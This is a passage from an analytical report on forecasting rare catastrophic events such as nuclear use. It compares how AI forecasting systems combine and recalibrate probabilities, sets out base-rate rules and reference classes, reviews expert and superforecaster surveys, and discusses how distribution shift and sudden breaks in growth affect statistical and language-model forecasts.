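Because the raw forecasts are too close to 50%, many developers use a formula to move them further away. The usual one is Platt scaling, which in its simplest form multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant. This is the same as raising the odds to the power of that constant. With a constant of 1.5, a forecast of 2% (odds of 1 to 49) becomes about 0.3% (odds of 1 to 343).

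The AIA Forecaster uses a constant of √3, about 1.73. Alur and colleagues took this value from earlier theoretical work to avoid tuning it to their own test questions. The formula leaves a forecast of 50% unchanged and has its greatest proportional effect at the extremes.

| Raw forecast | After multiplying log-odds by 1.5 | After multiplying by √3 | Reduction with √3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 33% | 1.2 times |
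| 30% | 22% | 19% | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 3.6% | 2.2% | 4.6 times |
| 5% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 8 times |
| 2% | 0.3% | 0.12% | 17 times |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.03% | 29 times |

On the 498 ForecastBench questions, this step improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, more than the supervisor did. Nearly all of that improvement must have come from the middle of the range. Alur and colleagues report that the largest gains were on raw forecasts of 60–80%, followed by those of 20–40%. If the true chance of a strike is 2% and the formula cuts the forecast to 0.12%, the Brier score worsens by only 0.00035 on average. The formula could make that mistake on half of all questions and still improve the overall score.

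For the same reason, the scores can't determine the right constant for small probabilities. Alur and colleagues found that a constant of 2.27 would have worked slightly better than √3 for their system on ordinary questions. But √3 turns a 2% forecast into about 1 in 850 and 2.27 turns it into about 1 in 6,900, so the change would have made the strike look eight times less likely.

The correction may also be wrong in principle for some rare events. Pushing a combined forecast further from 50% makes sense when several runs have each found different evidence pointing the same way, since all the evidence together would justify more confidence than any one run has. But five runs may all give 2% because that is the base rate and none of them found any relevant news. The formula treats any distance from 50% as evidence, so it would still push the forecast to near-certainty that A won't strike.

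The full version of Platt scaling adds a second constant that shifts every forecast up or down, but this doesn't solve the problem. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5 and then multiplying them by 7 would keep a 2% forecast at 2%, but it would also turn 50% into 87.5%. A developer who wants to sharpen mid-range forecasts and leave base-rate forecasts unchanged needs different corrections for different kinds of question, and enough resolved cases of each kind to fit them.

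Even on ordinary questions, the benefit varies from system to system. Metaculus found that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, using forecasts from two quarterly tournaments. Murphy saw small gains with Kimi K2.5 in early tests but no clear overall gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a survey of bot makers after the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus found that bots whose code pushed forecasts toward the extremes tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.30. That could be chance, since Metaculus tested 33 features on about 40 bots and found none statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. One bot maker told Metaculus they had removed a similar adjustment for multiple-choice questions because it seemed to take too much probability away from the outcomes that happened.

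### Limits on extreme forecasts

Many developers also set a minimum and a maximum for forecasts. Murphy's system limits each run to between 2% and 98%, or between 5% and 95% if the run hits its step limit before submitting an answer. The 2% minimum would have raised the first three of the five runs on the strike from 0.5%, 1% and 1% to 2% each, and the mean from 3.9% to 4.6%.

Limiting how extreme a bot's forecasts can be can improve its log score. Suppose a bot can answer either 2% or 0.1%. If the event doesn't happen, 0.1% scores about 0.019 points more than 2%. If it does happen, 0.1% scores 3.0 points less, which cancels the gains from 156 correct answers. So a 2% minimum improves the bot's average score if more than about one in 157 of its 0.1% forecasts turns out wrong. Bots make avoidable mistakes often enough for this to be a concern. Metaculus reports that some have mistaken an open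 question for a settled one and submitted a near-certain answer.

Metaculus's surveys of bot makers don't consistently link limits on forecasts to better scores. Metaculus surveyed 39 makers after its autumn 2025 tournament, 29 of whom had won prizes. Among the winners, 38% limited their forecasts, and doing so had a correlation of 0.48 with the score. Of the top 15, 47% used limits, compared with 29% of the other winners. In the spring 2026 survey, the correlation was −0.03. Neither survey is strong evidence, since the makers of only 48 of the 180 scored bots responded in spring, and better developers may use limits along with many other things that help.

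A minimum makes small probabilities hard to interpret, regardless of how it affects scores. A system that forecasts its minimum of 1% every month implies an 11% chance of a strike within a year. With Murphy's minimum of 2%, the figure is 22%. If the true risk is 1% a year, the 1% minimum overstates it about elevenfold. A government that monitored 100 pairs of peaceful states with a 2% minimum would receive forecasts implying two strikes a month. In such cases the number mainly reflects the developer's allowance for software mistakes, rather than the risk of a strike between the two states.

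### The same runs under different rules

The rules below come from the published systems or from their developers' tests. Each starts from the same five runs on the strike question. For the rules that Alur and colleagues tested, we give the Brier scores they report on the 498 ForecastBench questions.

| Rule | Answer to the strike question | Brier score in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Raise each run to at least 2%, then take the mean | 4.6% | – |
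| Mean | 3.9% | 0.1140 |
| Average the log-odds | 1.8% | – |
| Median | 1% | 0.1138 |
| Mean, then multiply log-odds by √3 | 0.4% | 0.1076 |
| Average the log-odds, then multiply by √3 | 0.09% | 0.1085 |

The highest answer is about fifty times the lowest. The last two rules have nearly the same Brier score, but one gives the strike a probability four times as high as the other does. None of these differences comes from information about A or B.

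### Calibration below 5%

A calibration curve for forecasts below 5% would show which rule is right, but nobody seems to have published one for machine forecasters. Alur and colleagues report results by ranges such as 20–40%, and ranges that wide group a 1% forecast with a 15% one. Murphy reports a calibration error of 0.083 on 80 questions, meaning that stated probabilities differed from observed frequencies by about eight percentage points on average. That error is larger than the whole range in which the strike forecast lies.

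FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes a test set of 1,515 yes/no questions about past events, and the company plans to include more very unlikely outcomes in future versions. Its results already suggest that rare, large mistakes separate good systems from slightly worse ones. When it ran Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort with two sets of research software, one version was ahead on 51% of questions but had the worse average score because its bad misses were larger.

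Counting how often forecast events happen would help show which multiplier is right. Of 1,000 events to which the runs give 2% before any adjustment, about 20 should happen if the raw forecasts are right, three if the correct multiplier is 1.5, and one if it is √3. Without such a count, a user given a forecast of 1% can still ask the developer for the separate runs, the rule that combined them, the multiplier and the minimum forecast the system allows. These details would show whether the 1% came from five runs that all gave 1%, from a forecast that was 7% before recalibration, or from the system's minimum.

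## Estimating a probability from few or no past cases

Forecasters, human or machine, usually start from a base rate. With no past cases, the base rate is 0%, which can't be right for a nuclear attack that several governments could order today. Statisticians have rules for estimating a usable probability from a record with no events, but each rule needs an assumption that can't come from the record itself.

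### Three rules for a record with no events

In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone can be that the sun will rise tomorrow if it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, adds one imaginary occurrence and one imaginary non-occurrence to the record. If an event has occurred in s of n trials, the rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that it will occur in the next one. The formula follows from assuming that, before the record was examined, every value from 0% to 100% was equally likely to be the true probability.

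No state has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945. If each year counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives 1/83, or about 1.2% a year. The Jeffreys estimate, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, adds only half an occurrence and half a non-occurrence, which gives 0.5/82, or about 0.6%. It assumes beforehand that probabilities near 0% or 100% are more likely than those in the middle. That suits nuclear use, which nobody would expect in about half of all years.

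The rule of three gives an upper limit instead of a best guess. When an event has not occurred in n trials, the 95% confidence interval for its probability runs from zero to about 3/n. For nuclear use, 81 years without an attack put the upper limit at about 3.7% a year. If the risk had been that high, the world would have had about a 5% chance of getting through those years without an attack. The record is also compatible with a risk of one in a million a year.

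| Rule | Formula | No use in 81 years | After one more year without use | After a use in the coming year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | (s + 1)/(n + 2) | 1.20% | 1.19% | 2.4% |
| Jeffreys | (s + ½)/(n + 1) | 0.61% | 0.60% | 1.8% |
| Rule of three (upper limit) | 3/n | 3.70% | 3.66% | does not apply |

Laplace's estimate is twice Jeffreys's only because, with no real events, the top of the fraction contains just the imaginary occurrence, and Laplace's is twice as large. Someone who added a tenth of an occurrence and nine-tenths of a non-occurrence would get about 0.12% a year from the same record. The 81 years limit how high the estimate can reasonably go, but how far below that limit to set it depends on what the forecaster believes about deterrence and the people who control the weapons.

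Counting in days instead of years hardly changes the estimate, since Laplace's rule then gives about 0.0034% a day, which is still 1.2% a year. The starting date matters more. Including 1945 gives one year of nuclear use in 82 and doubles Laplace's estimate to 2.4%. There are good reasons to leave 1945 out. Japan could not strike back, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) points out that it also didn't know such weapons existed, so the United States could not have used the threat of them to force a surrender. Still, a forecaster who always starts counting just after the last disaster will tend to underestimate the risk of the next one.

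### From an average year to a three-day crisis

Leaders are more likely to ask about a crisis than about an average year. If a risk of 1.2% a year is spread evenly across days, the risk over three days is 1 − (1 − 0.012)^(3/365), or about 0.01% (one in 10,000). That figure would reassure most people during a standoff between nuclear powers, but it assumes that the days of the standoff are no more dangerous than any others.

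A 1.2% annual risk of nuclear use, spread evenly over the year, gives about 0.01% for any three days. That low figure shouldn't reassure anyone during a crisis, because the risk is not the same every day. The Carnegie Endowment counts only a handful of crises since the Second World War in which nuclear use was even remotely plausible. Suppose there have been eight, each lasting three days, and that the risk on all other days was negligible. An average of 1.2% a year over 81 years would then mean a risk of about 12% per crisis, roughly 1,200 times the evenly spread figure.

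A forecaster could also count crises directly. None of the eight led to nuclear use, so Laplace's rule gives a 10% probability for the next one, and the Jeffreys estimate is 5.6%. The 95% upper limit is 31%, calculated exactly because the rule of three is inaccurate for so few trials. But the number eight is invented, and no official list exists. Counting 20 crises lowers the Laplace estimate to 4.5%, but a list that long probably includes mild crises, which would make the estimate too low for a severe one.

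Forecasters can also divide a crisis into steps and multiply the probabilities of the steps. The Carnegie Endowment did this in three workshops in 2024, where 36 nuclear experts, country specialists and skilled forecasters considered imaginary crises set in 2029. Each crisis began with 25 deaths, and participants estimated how likely it was to escalate from each threshold to the next: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, a nuclear detonation in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on a US state. They could also give probabilities for skipping a threshold, since a state might use a nuclear weapon without going on alert first.

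This method makes people spell out their reasoning, but it also multiplies their errors. If someone gives each of the five steps a 30% chance, the estimated probability of an attack on a US state is 0.24%. Doubling the chance of each step to 60% raises the estimate to 7.8%, which is 32 times as high. The Carnegie Endowment found an "extraordinary level of uncertainty" in the workshops and attributes it mainly to deep disagreement about how escalation works. The estimates are also easy to misread as the chance of a city being destroyed, because the workshops' definition of nuclear use included any detonation outside a state's own territory, even a remote test. Most participants thought a conflict was most likely to cross that threshold through a test or demonstration.

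### Choosing the reference class

Suppose someone wants the probability that India or Pakistan will use a nuclear weapon against the other in the coming year. The two countries have been openly nuclear-armed rivals since their tests in 1998. A forecaster could use only their record, or combine it with the records of five other pairs: the United States with Russia, China and North Korea, and China with Russia and India. The forecaster could also divide the worldwide estimate equally among the six pairs. The table applies Laplace's rule to each approach.

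| Reference class | Years without nuclear use | Estimate for India and Pakistan, per year |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan alone | 28 | 3.3% |
| Six pairs of nuclear-armed rivals combined | about 277 | 0.36% |
| The whole world, divided equally among the six pairs | 81 | 0.20% |

The highest estimate is more than 16 times the lowest. It is also higher than the 1.2% that the same rule gives for nuclear use anywhere in the world, which can't be right, because any nuclear attack by India or Pakistan would be included in that 1.2%. This happens because Laplace's rule gives high estimates for short records, such as 50% for two countries that acquired nuclear weapons yesterday.

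The two countries' own record is the most relevant, but it is so short that the imaginary occurrence largely determines the answer. The combined record is longer but includes countries separated by an ocean and with no disputed border. A sensible compromise is to start from 0.36% and raise it because India and Pakistan share a border and have clashed repeatedly, though how much to raise it is a guess. Statistical models of conflict onset can calculate such adjustments for coups and civil wars, but only because there are past cases to fit them to.

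Forecasters' answers depend on the same choices, such as which past years to count. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. One question was whether fighting between North and South Korea would kill more than 500 people in any calendar year before 2030. The background notes listed three such years since 1945, all during the Korean War, and 76 years without a prolonged conflict. Laplace's rule gives about 25% for the period when applied to that whole record, but about 8% when applied only to the years after the 1953 armistice. The experts' median forecast was 8% and the superforecasters' was 3.3%, so both groups seem to have given little weight to the Korean War.

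For India and Pakistan, the notes listed 1999 as the only year from 1989 to 2020 with more than 500 deaths. That rate implies about a 17% chance of another such year before 2030. The experts' median forecast was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 6.5%. The superforecasters may have had good reasons, but this shows that even people known for relying on base rates can depart from them by a factor of two or three.

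### Heavy tails and the long peace

Wars vary so much in size that a few account for most of the deaths, a pattern statisticians call heavy-tailed. The standard dataset on wars between states, Correlates of War, covers 95 wars from 1823 to 2003. They range from 1,000 battle deaths, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, finds that the sizes of wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths fit a power law with an exponent of 1.53. Under this law, wars with at least 100,000 battle deaths are only about 3.4 times rarer than wars with at least 10,000.

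Forecasters can extend a curve like this beyond the largest war on record to estimate the probability of a larger one. New wars between states have begun every 1.9 years on average, and just over half have passed 7,000 battle deaths. The curve therefore implies a risk of about 0.18% a year for a war with more than 100 million battle deaths. Changing the exponent by its standard error of 0.07 in either direction gives a range of 0.09% to 0.35%. The larger uncertainty is whether the curve applies to nuclear-armed states. Deterrence might stop a war long before it reached that size, or a nuclear exchange might bring it to that size within hours.

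The period since 1945 is often called the "long peace" because it has had relatively few large wars. If war has become less likely, forecasters should give older wars less weight. Clauset (2018) concluded in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* that the likelihood of a large war between states does not seem to have changed in 200 years.

Clauset defined a large war as one in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated alternative histories by keeping the date of each war and drawing its size at random from the full record. About 62% of these histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940, even though nothing in the simulation made war less likely over time. Under the same model, the chance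 of a war as deadly as the Second World War is 43% in any century.

Clauset estimates that the postwar pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years before chance became an implausible explanation for it. Even if there had been no large wars after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he says that a more detailed model, with information about who was fighting, where and why, might shorten the wait somewhat.

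Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reach a similar conclusion from 565 conflicts, including civil wars and mass killings by dictatorships, over 2,000 years. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people occurred on average 93 years apart, so sixty years without one would be unremarkable. If such conflicts occur at random at that rate, the chance of such a gap is about 52%. When they scaled past death tolls to today's world population, the average interval fell to 35 years, which lowers the chance to about 18%.

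They also found that average death tolls taken from the record are too low, because the record probably doesn't include conflicts as large as those that could occur. After scaling for population, conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths averaged about 18 million deaths in the data, but their model estimated the true average at 37 million. A forecaster who multiplies the chance of war by the average past death toll would therefore underestimate the expected harm by about half.

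The evidence is mixed. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) uses the same series of 95 wars and reports that battle deaths changed over time, with an identifiable turning point. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds no decline in unadjusted war sizes. The results depend heavily on the choice of test, as Clauset acknowledges, and on whether deaths are divided by population. Because population has grown so much, dividing by it tends to make violence appear to decline.

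Cirillo and Taleb concluded in 2015 that the data don't show whether the risk of large wars has declined. In a later version of the paper, a chapter of *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), they wrote that the risk has not been decreasing, which is more than the evidence supports. The rate of large wars halved after 1940, and Clauset's test can't determine whether that was due to chance. A forecaster could reasonably use the rate from before or after 1940. That twofold difference is much smaller than the difference between the estimates for India and Pakistan.

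### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

Any estimate assumes that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small probabilities, the chance of a mistake can matter more than the estimate itself. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a model gives a 0.01% chance of nuclear use during a standoff, but there is a 5% chance that the model is flawed, in which case the risk is 2%. The possibility that the model is sound contributes 0.01% × 0.95, or 0.0095%, to the overall risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 2% × 0.05, or 0.1%. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the model's estimate, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the model is flawed. If the model's forecast were 30%, the same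 5% chance of error would hardly change the estimate.

Ord and colleagues give several reasons to take such errors seriously. One study they cite estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7. The designers were leading physicists who knew how much was at stake. Forecasts of what a president will do in a crisis probably don't have a lower error rate.

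Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. One report put the risk of a collider at Brookhaven in New York producing matter that would destroy the Earth below about two in a billion per year. The argument took around 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere, far above the report's upper limit on the risk. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a flaw in the safety case. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however common such disasters were. The same bias affects estimates based on the 81 years without nuclear use, though only slightly, because most people would have survived a limited attack, and it is a greater problem for estimates of human extinction.

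Some published probabilities are much smaller than any argument could justify. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole made at the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. The chance of a mistake in the physics is far greater.

Ord and colleagues agree that a mistake in an estimate can generally mean the true risk is lower just as easily as higher, but when the estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. They also answer the objection that the problem can never be solved because every argument might be flawed. Independent arguments reduce the problem, they reply, since all of them would have to fail.

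The hardest part is deciding how likely the event would be if the reasoning were flawed. In the standoff example, changing that figure from 2% to 0.2% cuts the total from 0.11% to 0.02%, and changing it to 20% raises the total to 1%. A reasonable choice is the estimate the forecaster would have made without the model, such as a base rate from a broad reference class. The formula can't give a precise answer, but it shows that someone with 95% confidence in a model and a fallback estimate of 2% shouldn't report a probability below 0.1%.

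### Experts and superforecasters on nuclear war

Skilled forecasters can disagree widely about nuclear risk. The Carnegie Endowment reports that in March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear attack on London in the following month. The highest estimate, 0.02%, was about four million times the lowest.

Group medians are closer together. Williams and colleagues asked their participants for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters, and 10% in a survey of 401 members of the public. Answers also varied widely within groups, with the middle half of the experts ranging from 1% to 18.5% and the middle half of the superforecasters from 0.15% to 2.3%.

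| Event | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Deliberate nuclear detonation, other than a test, by 2030 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Detonation by a state that wrongly believes it is under attack, by 2030 | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Accidental detonation by 2030 | 1% | 0.05% |
| More than 500 deaths in a year in US–Russia fighting, by 2030 | 5% | 1.8% |
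| China invades Taiwan by 2030 | 25% | 19% |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons by 2030 | 25% | 30% |

The experts and superforecasters nearly agree about Taiwan and Iran, which analysts discuss constantly and where preparations are visible. They differ by a factor of 20 on accidental detonation, which has never happened. Both groups' forecasts are well below the estimates from simple rules. In 2024, Laplace's rule would have given about a 7% chance of nuclear use by 2030, compared with the experts' 1% and the superforecasters' 0.5% for a deliberate detonation. Both groups evidently think something more dependable than luck has prevented nuclear use for decades.

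Participants who gave higher estimates of a catastrophe pointed to conflicts involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and weaker arms control. Some feared that disinformation or a misunderstanding could cause a conflict to escalate. Those who gave lower estimates emphasised that no one has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, that leaders generally want to avoid destroying their own countries, and that safeguards have improved. Some added that killing 10 million people would require attacks on several major cities.

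These arguments don't fully explain the gap between experts and superforecasters. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly when Williams and colleagues asked whether deterrence is fragile and whether a nuclear strike would lead to retaliation. Both groups also agreed that fighting between the United States and Russia would roughly triple the risk of a catastrophe. The difference may lie in how each group turns similar beliefs into numbers. Superforecasters have years of practice on questions where low probabilities usually score well, while people who choose a career in nuclear policy may already be more worried about the subject.

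The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar gap in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* explains that the medians come from the final stage, after participants had seen each other's forecasts and tried to persuade each other. For nuclear weapons killing at least 10% of humanity by 2100, the median was 8% among about a dozen nuclear experts and 4% among 88 superforecasters. For a catastrophe of any kind on that scale, the experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 9%. For human extinction, the medians were 6% and 1%.

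The superforecasters' record is a reason to prefer their estimates, though it comes mostly from short-term questions. Their estimates are also hard to reconcile with each other. In 2022, their median probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people, by 2050 was about 1.8%. In 2024, their median probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045 was 1%. The far larger disaster received the higher probability, and the longer forecast period explains only part of the difference. The participants were not all the same, and the earlier forecasts came soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. But a government that relied on either median alone would be depending heavily on when the question was asked and who answered it.

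## Forecasting when the present differs from the past

All the methods described so far rely on past cases. Forecasters count them to get base rates, developers fit recalibration formulas to them, and language models train on accounts of them. Distribution shift is a change that makes new cases differ from those past cases. It takes two forms, which damage forecasts in different ways.

### New circumstances and new causes

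In the first form, circumstances change but the causes stay the same. For instance, more countries than usual may fall into economic crisis, while a crisis is as likely to lead to a coup as before. In the second form, the causes change, so the same circumstances lead to different outcomes. If a foreign power starts protecting governments from their own armies, a crisis that would once have led to a coup may no longer do so.

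Suppose a forecaster has learned from a long record that coups happen in 5% of country-years with an economic crisis and 0.5% of those without one. In a typical year, 10 of 100 countries are in crisis. The table shows what happens if the forecaster keeps using the 5% and 0.5% rates.

| Change | Coups forecast per year | Coups to expect per year | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
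| None | 0.95 | 0.95 | good | good |
| 50 countries are in crisis instead of 10 | 2.75 | 2.75 | good | about the same |
| Coups become twice as likely everywhere | 0.95 | 1.9 | forecasts half as high as they should be | about the same |
| Crises stop mattering and every country has a 0.95% risk | 0.95 | 0.95 | wrong for both groups | none |

The extra crises don't make this forecaster less accurate, because this forecaster has seen plenty of them. Someone who gave every country the average rate of 0.95% would do much worse, since the true average has nearly tripled. A forecaster facing a crisis three times as deep as any on record might also do much worse, because they would have to guess how the risk changes beyond the known range.

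Changed causes are harder to notice. In the last row, the forecaster gets the total number of coups right even though every individual forecast is wrong. When coups become twice as likely, the total does reveal the change, but so slowly that the causes may have changed again by then. After five years there would have been nine or ten coups instead of about five, and the old rate would produce nine or more about 5% of the time by chance.

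### Countries with no recent violence

Statistical models of civil conflict have been tested on new circumstances more thoroughly than machine forecasters have. These models compute each country's risk from data, and their best predictor is past violence. Mueller and Rauh (2019) point out in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* that past violence is little help to anyone trying to prevent a country's first war in a generation. Their "hard problem" is forecasting outbreaks in countries that have had no conflict for ten years.

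They used 3.8 million newspaper articles, which software sorted into topics such as economics, terror and the military. For each country, their model combined each topic's share of the coverage with the time since the last conflict. They retrained it every quarter from 2000 to 2017, using only information available at the time, and compared its forecasts with what happened next.

Mueller and Rauh (2021), a later version under the same title, uses monthly data and shows how much easier it is to forecast outbreaks where there has been recent conflict. Right after fighting stops, the chance that it resumes within a month is close to 40%. After ten years of peace, the chance of an outbreak is about 0.2% a month. Almost 90% of outbreaks come within two years of the previous conflict, so a model can do well on average just by predicting violence where it has recently occurred.

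One measure of discrimination is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case that ended in violence than to a randomly chosen case that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Using conflict history alone, Mueller and Rauh's model scored 0.92 across all countries but only 0.53 in the hard cases, which is statistically no better than guessing. Adding newspaper topics raised the score in hard cases to 0.79 but left the overall score at 0.92, so the overall score did not show the improvement. The parity between machine forecasters and superforecasters is also an average over mostly ordinary questions, and could hide a difference in the hard cases.

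A government deciding whether to act on a model's warnings also needs to know the model's recall, which is the share of outbreaks it warned about, and its precision, which is the share of its warnings that were followed by an outbreak. A model can always raise its recall by issuing more warnings, but this usually lowers its precision. The conflictforecast.org project, which grew out of Mueller and Rauh's work, publishes monthly forecasts for more than 170 countries. *Introducing a Global Dataset on Conflict Forecasts and News Topics* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024) reports the project's results for forecasts made since 2010.

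| Forecasts of armed conflict within a year | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Mueller and Rauh (2019), all countries | 10–50% | 60–80% |
| Mueller and Rauh (2019), no conflict for ten years | 10–50% | 10–20% |
| Mueller and colleagues (2024), all countries | just over 50% | above 80% |
| Mueller and colleagues (2024), no conflict for five years | 20% | about 20% |

Both sets of results show the same large drop, though they are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one defines armed conflict as at least 50 deaths in a quarter and the later one as 0.5 deaths per million inhabitants in a month. Out of 100 outbreaks in countries that had been peaceful for five years, the later model would warn of 20, miss 80 and raise about 80 false alarms. Its warnings are still useful, because about one in five would be followed by an outbreak, while the base rate in such countries is only a few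 percent a year. But a minister who had acted on several false alarms might reasonably start to ignore the warnings.

A user who mainly fears surprises may be better off with a less accurate model. Mueller and colleagues also publish forecasts based on news alone, which react more strongly to events because the model doesn't use data on how peaceful a country has been. In forecasts of whether violence would escalate over the next three months, the news-only model caught 82% of escalations, compared with 71% for the full model. But it correctly classified only 52% of the cases in which nothing changed, compared with 87% for the full model.

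The full model's discrimination held up from year to year through the Arab Spring and the Covid-19 pandemic, and improved slightly. In countries with five years of peace, it varied more but did not get steadily worse. This is the best evidence that forecasting skill can survive large changes in the world, but the project retrains the model every month, so the model never relies on outdated patterns for long. The yearly figures also measure only discrimination, and as the table of coups shows, a model can keep ranking countries correctly while all its probabilities are too low. Finally, the forecasts from before July 2021 are backtests, made after the events with later data held back.

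The largest gap is that Mueller and colleagues forecast violence within countries, not invasions of one state by another. Their record therefore can't be used to judge whether a similar model would have warned of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and wars between states are too rare for anyone to build an equivalent record for them.

### Language models and changing news

A language model cannot be updated every month in this way. It learns which events tend to follow others from training data that ends on a certain date. Developers fill the gap by letting the model search for recent information. This works well when only the circumstances have changed, because the model can read that a country is now in crisis and apply what it knows about crises. It works less well when the causes of events have changed, because news reports seldom contain the new base rate.

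The seizure of Maduro is an example. A model trained before January 2026 learned from decades in which American troops almost never captured a foreign ruler. It can find out about the raid in seconds, but it still has to decide whether to treat the raid as one more rare exception or as the start of a new policy. The older the model's training data, the more of these decisions it has to make.

Extra news doesn't always help, even over short periods. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four language models on 150 questions, 25 in each of six fields, from January to July 2025, after the models' training data had ended. The models first answered without search tools, then with up to ten news extracts published before each question was written.

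Without news, the models got 84–88% of the geopolitical questions right, their best result in any field, compared with 40–56% in finance. This doesn't necessarily show skill at geopolitics, because questions about treaties and wars tend to resolve "no", and someone who always answered "no" might have done as well. News improved all four models' accuracy in finance, but in geopolitics it made three of them less accurate and left GPT-5's accuracy unchanged. Two of those three got one fewer question right and GPT-4.1 got three fewer, so the drops could easily be chance.

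One question was whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model correctly answered "no", citing precedent and the obstacles to such a policy. After reading headlines that tariffs were likely to reach that level, it switched to "yes". In effect, it treated the headlines as evidence that the old pattern no longer applied. That inference is sometimes right, and a forecaster who never makes it will miss real breaks with the past.

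The probabilities from this test are less reliable than the yes/no answers. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitical questions but had a Brier score of 0.40. If each probability had been on the same side of 50% as its answer, the score could not have been worse than 0.34. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4.1 sometimes gave its confidence in a "no" and the scoring treated that figure as the probability of a "yes".

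### Growth that suddenly stops

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that more capable language models do worse than less capable ones on one kind of forecast. They had computer players compete in Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilisations build cities, trade and fight wars. Partway through each game, they stopped play and gave language models a written description of the situation, then asked what would happen next. The games were newly generated, so their outcomes could not have been in any model's training data.

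Each question had a yes/no version, such as whether the Romans would have more money at turn 180 than at turn 60, and a numeric version, such as how much money they would have. For the numeric version, the model gave five estimates, ranging from the 10th percentile (a 10% chance that the true amount would be lower) to the 90th.

On the yes/no questions, models with higher scores on general AI benchmarks tended to make better forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.45 between capability and accuracy. On the questions about amounts, the correlation was 0.67 for the nearest date but fell steadily to −0.42 for the most distant one (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). This decline came almost entirely from the highest of the five values. More capable models set it too high because they detected fast growth in a treasury or population and allowed for it to continue. In these games, the growth often didn't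 continue, and in 91% of them the treasury lost more than 40% of its peak value.

Yes/no scoring doesn't reveal this mistake because it covers only one threshold. Suppose a treasury holds 100 coins and two forecasters both give an 80% chance that it will hold more by a later date. The first also gives a 90% chance that it will hold fewer than 300 coins, while the second gives a 90% chance that it will hold fewer than 3,000. If the treasury ends up with 120 coins, both get a Brier score of 0.04. The score that Merrill and colleagues use for the 90% values penalizes an overestimate by a tenth of its size, so the penalty is 18 points for the first forecaster and 288 for the second.

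To find out which feature of the games was responsible, Merrill and colleagues generated 50 artificial epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down. They showed the models only the rising part, as plain numbers. More capable models again did worse (correlation −0.62). When growth was linear but followed by similar drops, more capable models did better (0.61). The problem therefore appeared only when the sudden break followed fast-accelerating growth.

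Similar results appeared in real data on Covid-19 cases, American house prices and hyperinflation. The researchers chose those series because they knew that growth had stopped, so the results don't show how often the problem would arise in practice. The measles test was fairer because it used every suitable season in the United States from 1928 to 1962, a total of 1,339 state-level records, without selecting for severity. The correlation was 0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 for forecasts 20 weeks ahead. Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no clear effect. Some models' training data probably covered these events, but that should have improved their forecasts.

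Telling the models what the numbers represented reversed the problem for Covid-19 and reduced it for house prices, but made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. In its response about Brazil's inflation in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices. It then wrote "But following the trend..." and gave a middle estimate about seven million times too high.

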